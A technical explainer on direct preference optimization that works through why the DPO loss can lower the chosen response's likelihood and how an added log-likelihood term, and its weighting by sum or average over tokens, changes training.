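# Keeping preferred responses likely in direct preference optimization

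## What does direct preference optimization leave open about the preferred response?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it spread fast. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

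The DPO loss depends on how much training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, not on the preferred response's final probability. A model can therefore reach a loss near zero on a pair while becoming much less likely to write the response that annotators preferred. Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss to prevent this.

### From preference pairs to a loss

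A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Long responses have very small probabilities, and a log-probability of -250 is not unusual.

Training usually starts from a model pretrained on a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the log-probability of good example responses, teaching the model to imitate them. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$. In each pair, a human or another model has chosen one response, $y_w$, and rejected the other, $y_l$. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, has 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair.

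To fit a model to comparisons, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if $y_1$ scores 5 higher, it is about 99.3%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probability.

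The older recipe has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy (the language model, viewed as a distribution over responses) with high reward that stays near a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. Staying near means paying a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model itself writes. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

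$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward. The reward of a response is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

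Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a developer can compute. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. With $u$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response and $v$ for that of the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

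$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta u - \beta v)$$

A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, and the margin, $m$, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The model being trained normally starts out identical to the reference model, so the margin starts at 0 and the loss at $\log 2$, about 0.69.

The gradient is short enough to read directly:

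$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step combines a push up on the chosen response with an equally weighted push down on the rejected one. Both are scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which is one half at the start and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. A small enough step on a single pair will not shrink the difference between the two log-probabilities, but it can still lower the chosen one, because both responses share the same parameters and the push against the rejected response can also reduce the probability of the chosen response.

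### Two models with the same loss

Add a constant $c$ to both log-ratios. The margin becomes $\beta[(u + c) - (v + c)]$, where $u$ and $v$ are the original log-ratios, and $c$ drops out. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two models trained on the same pair:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | -10 | +10 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | -60 | -40 |
| Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | -1, -6 | +1, -4 |
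| Margin | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | about 0.007 | about 0.007 |

Model A is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response, and Model B is about 22,000 times more likely. Both have the same loss and the same factor $\sigma(-m)$, which has fallen to about 0.0067, roughly a seventy-fifth of its starting value. This pair therefore provides almost no gradient to restore the chosen response's probability under Model A. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and modifies the loss to remove it.

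Rafailov and colleagues recognized this invariance when they introduced DPO. They prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, and they correctly conclude that it does not matter which one is recovered. But their result concerns a shift in the reward of every response to a prompt. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so it cannot make all responses 22,000 times less likely at once, and the constant is fixed in that setting. A training set typically contains only two of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. The probabilities of those two can rise or fall together by any amount, provided that the probabilities of responses outside the data change to keep the total at one.

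### Where the probability can go

The smallest case that shows this has no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give them true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reference model that assigns them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset is a single pair in which a beats b. Because the reference model treats a and b alike, its terms cancel and the loss becomes

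$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi(b) = 0$, whatever positive value $\pi(a)$ has. Liu and colleagues list one possible outcome in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which makes $c$, the worst response, five times as likely as it was originally. A much worse policy, which writes $a$ 1% of the time and $c$ 99% of the time, also has a loss of exactly zero. Adding a term that raises $\log\pi(a)$ would make the policy that always writes $a$ the only minimum. Liu and colleagues derive this remedy from a theory of pessimism about rewards.

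The data contain no evidence that c is bad. If c were the best of the three responses, the same drift would be an improvement. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a similar case, in which DPO can lower the probability of both responses in the pair and correctly raise that of a better response absent from the data. The loss alone does not distinguish a drift toward a better response from a drift toward a worse one, so the outcome depends on how the model generalizes.

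Liu and colleagues adapted the example from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, whose reference model never writes c at all. Their DPO solution writes it 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not end up there, since any probability on c would make the penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove the general relation too: every policy that the two-stage recipe can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but some minimizers of the DPO loss are out of the two-stage recipe's reach. They then trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised one response that the preference data did not cover from a probability of 0.11 to 0.23. The version in Liu and colleagues is the more telling one for language models, I would say the fairer one, because

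 a language model gives every string at least some probability.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend the result from a single pair to any number of pairs. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of each response independently. Under these assumptions, the policies that minimize the loss are exactly those that give every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a nonzero probability, however small. The second assumption is false for real models, which do not have a separate parameter for every response. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it seems, because preference data often have one annotation per pair and the model has billions of parameters to fit them with.

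### Why beta does not remove the freedom

In the reinforcement learning objective, a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference. This is not necessarily true in DPO, even though DPO starts from that objective and has the same beta in its loss. In the three-response formula, if $\pi(b)$ is zero, then $(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta$ is zero for every positive beta, so a larger beta does not constrain $\pi(a)$ any further.

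Beta changes how large a gap between the log-ratios is needed for a given margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires a difference of 50, and at $\beta = 1$ it requires a difference of 5. Neither setting fixes the values of the two log-ratios. Fisch and colleagues argue that beta can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change which solution training approaches. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the gradient, where beta affects the weight on each pair but not the direction of the update. Slowing the approach can help, since real training runs stop well short of the minimum, but it depends on tuning and gives no guarantee.

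This happens because the KL penalty is an average over the trained model's responses, and DPO never samples from the trained model. In the example of Liu and colleagues, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.80 for the policy that always writes a, 0.86 for the even split between a and c, and 2.23 for the policy that writes c 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning would penalize these policies by different amounts, but the DPO loss is zero for all three.

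Song and colleagues prove this as a theorem. If there is a response that the reference model never writes, a policy can have an infinite KL divergence even when its implicit rewards are nearly correct, on average, for the responses that the reference model does write. Their proof again uses three responses. The policy makes the two that the reference model writes slightly less likely than they should be and gives the missing probability to the third. They also prove the converse, that DPO performs well when the reference model gives every response a reasonable share of probability, though few would expect a reference model to do this for text.

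They also tested a fix that adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated on the model's own samples. On summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the reference model was about 49, compared with 69 for plain DPO, and the win rate with GPT-4 as judge was 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. So, at least in that setup, beta alone had allowed the model to drift a good deal from the reference. The fix requires generating text during training, which accounts for much of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid.

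### Four ways to anchor the loss

Chosen responses do become less likely in practice, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, tracks the implicit rewards of both responses during DPO training. The chosen response's reward rises briefly and then declines steadily, while the rejected response's reward also falls. DPO achieved the margin between them largely by making both responses less likely.

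Any remedy within the loss has to make it depend on the absolute probability of at least one response. Such an addition is an anchor, and the proposals fall into four kinds, which treat Models A and B differently:

- A constant pull upward adds the negative log-probability of the chosen response to the loss, with some weight $\alpha$. Model A's loss is then higher than Model B's by $20\alpha$, and the pull continues however wide the margin gets.
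- A one-sided floor adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Model A pays for its log-ratio of -10. Model B pays nothing, and would pay nothing at +1 either.
- Two-sided targets assign each implicit reward a value and penalize misses in both directions. With targets of +2.5 and -2.5, for instance, the squared errors add up to 24.5 for Model A and 4.5 for Model B, although both have the margin of 5 that the targets imply.
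- A limit on the rejected response weakens or stops the downward push once that response is unlikely enough. A cutoff at a log-ratio of -40 would end the direct push long before Model A's -60. The chosen response gets no support of its own from this, only relief from whatever part of its fall came from the push against its rival.

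## What does a log-likelihood term on the chosen response change in training?

The most direct anchor adds to the DPO loss the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimizes, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = -\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss to train a model on reasoning problems. They divide the NLL by the number of tokens in the response, so their alpha corresponds to a much smaller alpha in the formulas below.

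Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Each points in the direction in parameter space in which that log-probability rises fastest. Let $s = \beta\sigma(-m)$, the weight that DPO puts on both. The gradient of the new loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = -\big[(s+\alpha)\,g_w - s\,g_l\big]$$

The chosen response gets an upward push of $s+\alpha$, and the rejected one still gets a downward push of $s$.

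### How the update changes

On a single pair, plain DPO's step always points along $g_w - g_l$, and beta and the margin change only its length. The NLL term turns the step toward $g_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $s$ is 0.05 at the start of training, so an alpha of 0.05 makes the upward push on the chosen response twice as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. When the margin reaches 5, $s$ is about 0.0007 and the upward push is about 76 times as strong. Training on the pair therefore shifts from contrasting the two responses to almost entirely imitating the chosen one.

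The NLL term also keeps pushing up the chosen response's likelihood after the DPO part of the update has faded. In the previous section, Model A had a margin of 5, and plain DPO gave its chosen response an upward push of only 0.0007. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the push would be 0.0507. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) treat this persistence as a drawback as well as a remedy, because the NLL term increasingly dominates the update as the DPO part fades.

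The coefficient on the log-likelihood term is constant, but the size of the term's gradient varies somewhat. At each token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as the probability of the correct token approaches one. The gradient is therefore largest on tokens that have become unlikely under the model, where a stronger correction is desirable.

### When the chosen response rises

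A positive alpha doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely at a given step. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta[(s+\alpha)g_w - s\,g_l]$. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\big[(s+\alpha)\,\|g_w\|^2 - s\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big]$$

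This is positive exactly when

$$\alpha > \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1\right)$$

The fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients times the ratio of their lengths, $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. If it is below 1, plain DPO already raises the chosen response's likelihood, and any alpha works. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the fraction can exceed 1 only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, however closely the two align.

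Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, report that the rejected gradient often is longer. They call the dependence of each log-probability on the other response's gradient gradient entanglement, and they derive conditions for margin-based losses in general. If a loss pushes the chosen response up with weight $d_w$ and the rejected one down with weight $d_l$, then to first order

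$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{the chosen response does not fall}$$

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \frac{d_l}{d_w}\,\|g_l\|^2 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{the rejected response does not rise}$$

In DPO, the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ both equal $s$. The NLL term changes only $d_w$, to $s+\alpha$, which relaxes the first condition and tightens the second. Therefore $\alpha$ also has an upper limit if the likelihood of the rejected response is supposed to fall.

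Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 100$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 200$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = 120$, so the cosine similarity of the two gradients is about 0.85. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response becomes more likely if $\alpha$ exceeds $0.05 \times (1.2 - 1) = 0.01$. The table gives the changes after one step, in units of the step size.

| Alpha | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap between them |
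|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | -4 | +3 |
| 0.005 | -0.5 | -3.4 | +2.9 |
| 0.02 | +1 | -1.6 | +2.6 |
| 0.05 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.2 | +19 | +20 | -1 |

DPO's upward push on the chosen response raises its log-likelihood by 5, but the push against the rejected response lowers it by 6. The NLL term adds $100\alpha$, so the chosen response stops falling once $\alpha$ reaches 0.01. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 only halves the fall. If the rejected gradient were three times as long as the chosen one, with the same cosine between them, the threshold would be about 0.078, nearly eight times as high.

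In the last row, the NLL term raises the rejected response more than the chosen one it is meant to support. The term changes the chosen log-probability by $\alpha\|g_w\|^2$ and the rejected one by $\alpha\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. To first order, the rejected change is larger whenever plain DPO lowers the chosen response, so the NLL term's contribution to the margin is negative in exactly the cases where likelihood displacement happens.

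Supervised training on the chosen responses alone, which is the limit of a very large alpha, shows a milder version of this. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The rejected responses also became more likely, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues also saw the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses rise together on math problems.

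### Why one alpha does not fit a whole run

In the example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls as long as $\alpha/s$ is between 0.2 and about 0.67. Such a range exists for any pair on which plain DPO lowers the rejected response, unless the two gradients are exactly parallel. But $s$ shrinks as the margin grows, so with a fixed $\alpha$, $\alpha/s$ eventually exceeds the upper limit.

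If the gradients kept the same lengths and angle throughout training, which they won't, the chosen response's likelihood would fall with $\alpha = 0.005$ until the margin reached about 1.1. It would then rise while the rejected response's likelihood continued to fall, up to a margin of about 2.5. After that both would rise, and the margin would stop growing at about 4.1. A small $\alpha$ can therefore be too weak to stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling early in training but still raise it later. Whether that likelihood ends above its starting point depends on how far it fell in the first phase.

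Yuan and colleagues suggest staying inside the range by dividing each gradient by its own length. The ratio of the two pushes is then $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ at every margin, which is 1.41 in the example. This method requires separate gradients for the two responses, whereas the NLL term reuses a log-probability that DPO has already computed.

Cho and colleagues show the same difficulty by plotting the loss for a single pair against the probabilities of its two responses. With a small alpha, the plot looks much like plain DPO's, even though any positive alpha moves the exact minimum to the point where the model always writes the chosen response. A small alpha therefore changes where training would end if it ran indefinitely, but it may have little effect on the part of the path that a real run covers.

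### How aligned the gradients are

The condition matters mainly when the two gradients point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues measured the cosine between them while training Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, and their plots show values of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.85, plain DPO makes the chosen response less likely once the rejected gradient is about 18% longer than the chosen one.

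Much of the alignment between the two responses' gradients comes from text they share. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When each response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the cosine between the gradients soon turned negative and the chosen response became more likely. When the same words were added after both labels, the cosine became positive and the chosen response became less likely, and the drop was larger when the added text was longer. The gradients of the two label tokens pointed in different directions, while those of some shared tokens were almost identical.

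The supervised term acts on every token of the chosen response, so it raises the probability of the words shared with the rejected response as well as the label. This corrects the drop in probability that, according to the theory, occurs in the shared words after the label. The rejected response also becomes more likely, because it contains most of the same words.

In the experiments on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall under DPO, whereas that of the chosen response rose consistently under the losses that include a supervised term. These results fit the analysis better than those of the sentiment experiment. There, with the longer labels, the chosen response's log-probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too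 loose.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that explanation. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, they compared first-order estimates with actual changes in likelihood after one update, and for DPO the two were almost perfectly correlated. However, they tracked responses written by the final model, not the chosen responses in the data. Other gaps between the derivation and practice could matter as much. A real update averages over a batch of pairs, so a response's probability also depends on the gradients of other examples, and common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient parameter by parameter. I would use the inequality to explain what makes displacement likely, but not to calculate an alpha.

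### Supervised training beforehand and KL penalties

A supervised term in the DPO loss can help keep chosen responses likely even if the model has already been fine-tuned on them, as many developers do before DPO. Pang and colleagues tested this on grade-school math problems, training with and without the NLL term from both the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a version of it fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. From both starts, the chosen solutions became more likely with the term and less likely without it, and the drop was larger from the fine-tuned start. The margin kept growing in all four runs.

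Supervised fine-tuning before DPO raises the chosen response's starting likelihood but adds no term to the later DPO gradient. The fine-tuned checkpoint normally becomes the reference model, so both log-ratios start again at zero. The first-order condition suggests why the chosen response's likelihood can then fall even more. Fine-tuning makes the chosen tokens more probable, which reduces the norm of $g_w$, and if the norm of $g_l$ shrinks less, the threshold for alpha rises.

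A KL penalty to the reference model, by contrast, has no gradient at the start of training, because it is at its minimum when the two models are identical. It also does very little to keep a particular chosen response likely, because it averages over the trained model's own responses. A response with a log-probability of -250 contributes almost nothing to that average, so the model could make it another 22,000 times less likely while barely increasing the penalty.

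The NLL term, by contrast, specifically raises the probability of the chosen response, starting from the first training step. Its minimum is at probability one, not at the reference model's probability. Cho and colleagues point out that it amounts to a KL divergence in the other direction, from the distribution of chosen responses to the model. It pulls the model toward the data, and weighting it heavily can move the model far from the reference model.

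### Earlier losses with a supervised part

The idea of combining a comparison with imitation is about as old as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed the following loss for learning from human feedback, where $y_t$ is a target response:

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x)$$

The comparison term applies at full strength until the chosen log-probability exceeds the rejected one by $\delta$, then drops to zero, whereas DPO's weakens gradually. The loss contains no reference model. The log-likelihood term's target can be a response other than the chosen one. Zhao and colleagues used either the example from the supervised dataset or the best-ranked of several responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. When the target differs from the chosen response, the term supports the chosen response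 only to the extent that the two responses' gradients align, so its contribution is $\lambda\langle g_w, g_t\rangle$ instead of $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$.

Zhao and colleagues describe their supervised term as similar to a KL penalty, which seems to contradict the distinction above. The choice of target explains most of the apparent contradiction. Their model has just been fine-tuned on the supervised examples, so it starts near the minimum of that term, and moving away in any direction increases it. A model that has never trained on the chosen responses would not start near the minimum of a log-likelihood term on them.

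Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed a loss for machine translation, known as CPO, that is closer to DPO plus NLL:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Contrastive preference optimization replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, which cancels out of the comparison and saves the memory and computation of a second model. The supervised term, whose weight is fixed at 1, comes from constraining the model to stay close to the distribution of preferred translations.

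Without a reference model, the weight on a pair depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the current model. If the chosen response has a log-probability of -200 and a shorter rejected one has -150, then at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO starts with a $\sigma(-m)$ of 0.5, while the corresponding factor in CPO is 0.993. The CPO factor stays above 0.5 until the chosen response becomes the more likely of the two, however much training has already raised its probability relative to the rejected one.

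In ORPO, Hong and colleagues merge supervised and preference training into a single stage, with neither a reference model nor fine-tuning beforehand. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities of the two responses after length normalization, that is, the geometric means of their token probabilities. The loss is

$$-\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

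Here the supervised part has weight 1, and the comparison is added with a weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for the paper's models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison uses odds, $p/(1-p)$, so it depends slightly on absolute probabilities even without the supervised part. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.25, the odds ratio is 3. Halving both probabilities leaves their ratio at 2, so a loss that compares log-probabilities would not change. But the odds ratio falls to 2.33, which raises the comparison loss from 0.29 to 0.36.

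Hong and colleagues repeated their OPT-350M experiment with this loss and a $\lambda$ of 1. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose about as much as under supervised training alone, but the likelihood of the rejected responses, which had also risen in the original experiment, now fell.

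## How heavily should the log-likelihood term be weighted?

With an alpha of 1, the supervised term can be twenty times as strong as the DPO part of the update if the code sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in the chosen response, or a tenth as strong if it averages them. Researchers do both, often with the same symbol for the weight, so a published alpha means little unless the reader knows which quantity it multiplies.

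### Sums and averages

The log-ratio in DPO is a sum over tokens. DPO therefore pushes up every token of the chosen response with the full weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, however long the response is. A summed NLL term adds $\alpha$ to the weight on each token. Pang and colleagues use length normalization, which divides the term by the number of tokens $L$, so each token gets only $\alpha/L$. The strength of the averaged term relative to DPO's own push on the chosen response is then

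$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{L\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)} = \frac{\alpha}{L\beta}\,(1+e^{m})$$

The same formula holds for a summed term, with $L$ replaced by 1. DPO's weight is 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero. The table compares this weight with an alpha of 1.

| NLL term with alpha 1 | Weight per token | Relative to DPO at the start | Margin at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, any length | 1 | 20 | None, always larger |
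| Averaged over 20 tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged over 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Averaged over 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Averaged over 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.02 | 4.6 |

Averaging the log-likelihood term over tokens makes it twenty times weaker on a 1,000-token response than on a 50-token one in the same dataset. Liu and colleagues tried averaging in some of their experiments because a summed loss gives long responses more total influence than short ones. But DPO's push doesn't shrink with length, so averaging leaves long responses less protected from displacement.

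In the worked example in the previous section, the chosen response's log-probability rose from the first step only if its weight exceeded 0.01. With an alpha of 1, a term averaged over tokens has a weight of 1 divided by the response length, which exceeds 0.01 only for responses of fewer than 100 tokens. A 200-token response with the same gradient geometry would have a weight of 0.005, and its log-probability would fall until the margin reached about 1.1. ORPO largely avoids this problem by applying length normalization to both the comparison and the supervised term.

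Some code instead averages over all the tokens of the chosen responses in a batch. Every token then has the same weight, as with a sum, but that weight depends on the average length of those responses.

The loss values seen during training are a poor guide to how strongly each term affects the model, because that depends on how fast each loss changes with the response's log-probability. For example, a 200-token response with a log-probability of -250 has an averaged NLL of 1.25, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. But raising the log-probability by 1 lowers the averaged NLL by 0.005 and the DPO loss by about 0.05, so the DPO term is about ten times as strong.

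### Does the supervised term take over?

Cho and colleagues argue that an $\alpha$ large enough to fully correct DPO's faults also makes the supervised term dominate the update, which pulls the model away from the reference and raises the risk of overfitting. They calculate that at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, values they call common, the supervised term contributes at least ten times as much as the DPO term to the update on the chosen response.

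The calculation is correct for the paper's summed loss, and even conservative. DPO's weight can't exceed 0.1 because $\sigma(-m)$ can't exceed 1. The log-likelihood term's weight is 20 times DPO's at the start and about 1,500 times at a margin of 5.

If the log-likelihood term is averaged over the response's $L$ tokens, the guaranteed ratio is $10/L$ instead of 10. At the start of training, the ratio then reaches ten only for responses of one or two tokens. A 200-token response reaches it at a margin of about 5.3, when DPO's push on the pair has nearly vanished. Pang and colleagues averaged the term this way in their math experiments and settled on the same values, a beta of 0.1 and an alpha of 1, after trying alphas of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. For a 200-token solution at that beta, those alphas give the log-likelihood term 2.5% to 20% of DPO's initial push, far below a tenfold ratio.

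Their training curves also give a rough test of whether the supervised term dominated. Supervised training alone raised the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected solutions, whereas with the combined loss the likelihood of the rejected ones fell. If the supervised term had dominated throughout, the combined run should have looked much more like the supervised one. At least in this setup, the preference comparison still had plenty of influence when the supervised term's weight was large enough to reverse the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood.

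Under either convention, though, the supervised term eventually outweighs the DPO term, because only DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, even an averaged supervised term on a 200-token response is about 1,100 times as strong as the DPO term. The effect on the model depends on how long training continues after that point.

To show the effect in a demanding case, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 64,000 examples. They used a learning rate 50 to 100 times as high as in their main experiments. With an alpha of 1, the probabilities of the chosen responses approached 100% and those of the rejected ones approached 0%. When asked to solve $x^2 + 3 = 12$, the model produced a long chain of meaningless fractions.

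That is clearly overfitting, but it is hard to blame on the supervised term. Plain DPO, trained the same way, repeated one line of algebra over and over. Both models had drifted very far from the reference model, with a reported KL divergence of 372 for plain DPO and 347 for the run with the term. The run with the term also repeated each pair 100 times, whereas Pang and colleagues made at most about one and a half passes through their data (5,000 steps of 16 pairs, on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs).

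It is unclear whether the Qwen runs summed or averaged the log-likelihood term. The formula in the paper is a sum, and the training code builds on TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining. We can't tell from the curves, because after so many passes either version would have overwhelmed the DPO part. The tenfold ratio is therefore correct for the loss as written, but may not apply to the models that Cho and colleagues trained.

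### Loss contours at four weights

Cho and colleagues' second argument is that alpha is hard to set. They plot the loss against the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses for alphas of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At 0.01 and 0.1, the plot looks much like plain DPO's. At 1, the loss favours a high probability for the chosen response and a low one for the rejected response, as intended. At 10, the supervised term overwhelms the rest of the loss, and they expect the model to move far from the reference.

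The slopes of the loss at the reference model's position help explain these maps. The values below assume $\beta = 0.1$ and show how fast the loss falls as each probability moves in the desired direction.

| Alpha | Raising the chosen probability | Lowering the rejected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.5 |

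At some alpha between 0.1 and 1, raising the chosen response's probability starts to reduce the loss faster than lowering the rejected one's. An alpha of 0.1 already triples the loss's slope for the chosen response, but the steepest descent still comes mostly from lowering the rejected response's probability. The rejected response has a probability of 0.1 and the chosen one 0.4, and the logarithm is steeper at the lower probability.

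The maps are weaker evidence of sensitivity to the weight than they appear. The four values are a factor of ten apart, and only a weight of 1 works. The range of weights that work could be narrow, or it could cover most of the range from 0.1 to 10, in which case the method would not be hard to tune.

They are also a poor guide to long responses. A response with a probability of 0.4 is usually very short, often a single word, and for one token the sum and the average of the log-probabilities are the same. A developer who averages would need an alpha of 200 to put a coefficient of 1 on the log-probability of a 200-token response. This is not a recommendation, since the gradients in a real model depend on much more than two probabilities. But it shows why the "good" value of 1 in the maps and the value of 1 that Pang and colleagues chose are not evidence for the same setting.

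### A much smaller weight that is less small than it looks

Liu and colleagues write the weight of the supervised term as $\eta\beta$, so $\alpha = \eta\beta$ in the notation used here. Dividing by DPO's weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{\eta}{\sigma(-m)}$$

Beta cancels under this convention, so changing it doesn't affect the balance between the log-likelihood and preference terms at any given margin. With a separate alpha, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the log-likelihood term five times weaker relative to the preference term unless alpha rises too.

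For their two main models, each with about 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues chose an eta of 0.005 by validation loss rather than using the value their theory prescribes. The supervised term therefore starts at 1% of the DPO part and equals it at a margin of about 5.3. Their training settings also include the values 0.01 and 0.05, which are most likely the two models' betas, since the text gives eta separately. Those betas give an alpha of 0.00005 for one model and 0.00025 for the other. If the values were etas instead, the supervised term would start at 2% and 10% of the DPO part.

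The smaller of these is 1/20,000 of the alpha that Pang and colleagues used, but on a 200-token response the log-likelihood term's relative weight is only ten times smaller.

This conversion assumes that the main experiments summed the log-likelihood over tokens, and there are two reasons to think they did. First, Liu and colleagues introduce averaging over tokens as a new variant of their loss when they turn to math, reasoning and coding tasks. Second, an averaged term with the original eta would start at 0.005% of the DPO part on a 200-token response, which seems far too weak to explain why the term greatly reduced the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood.

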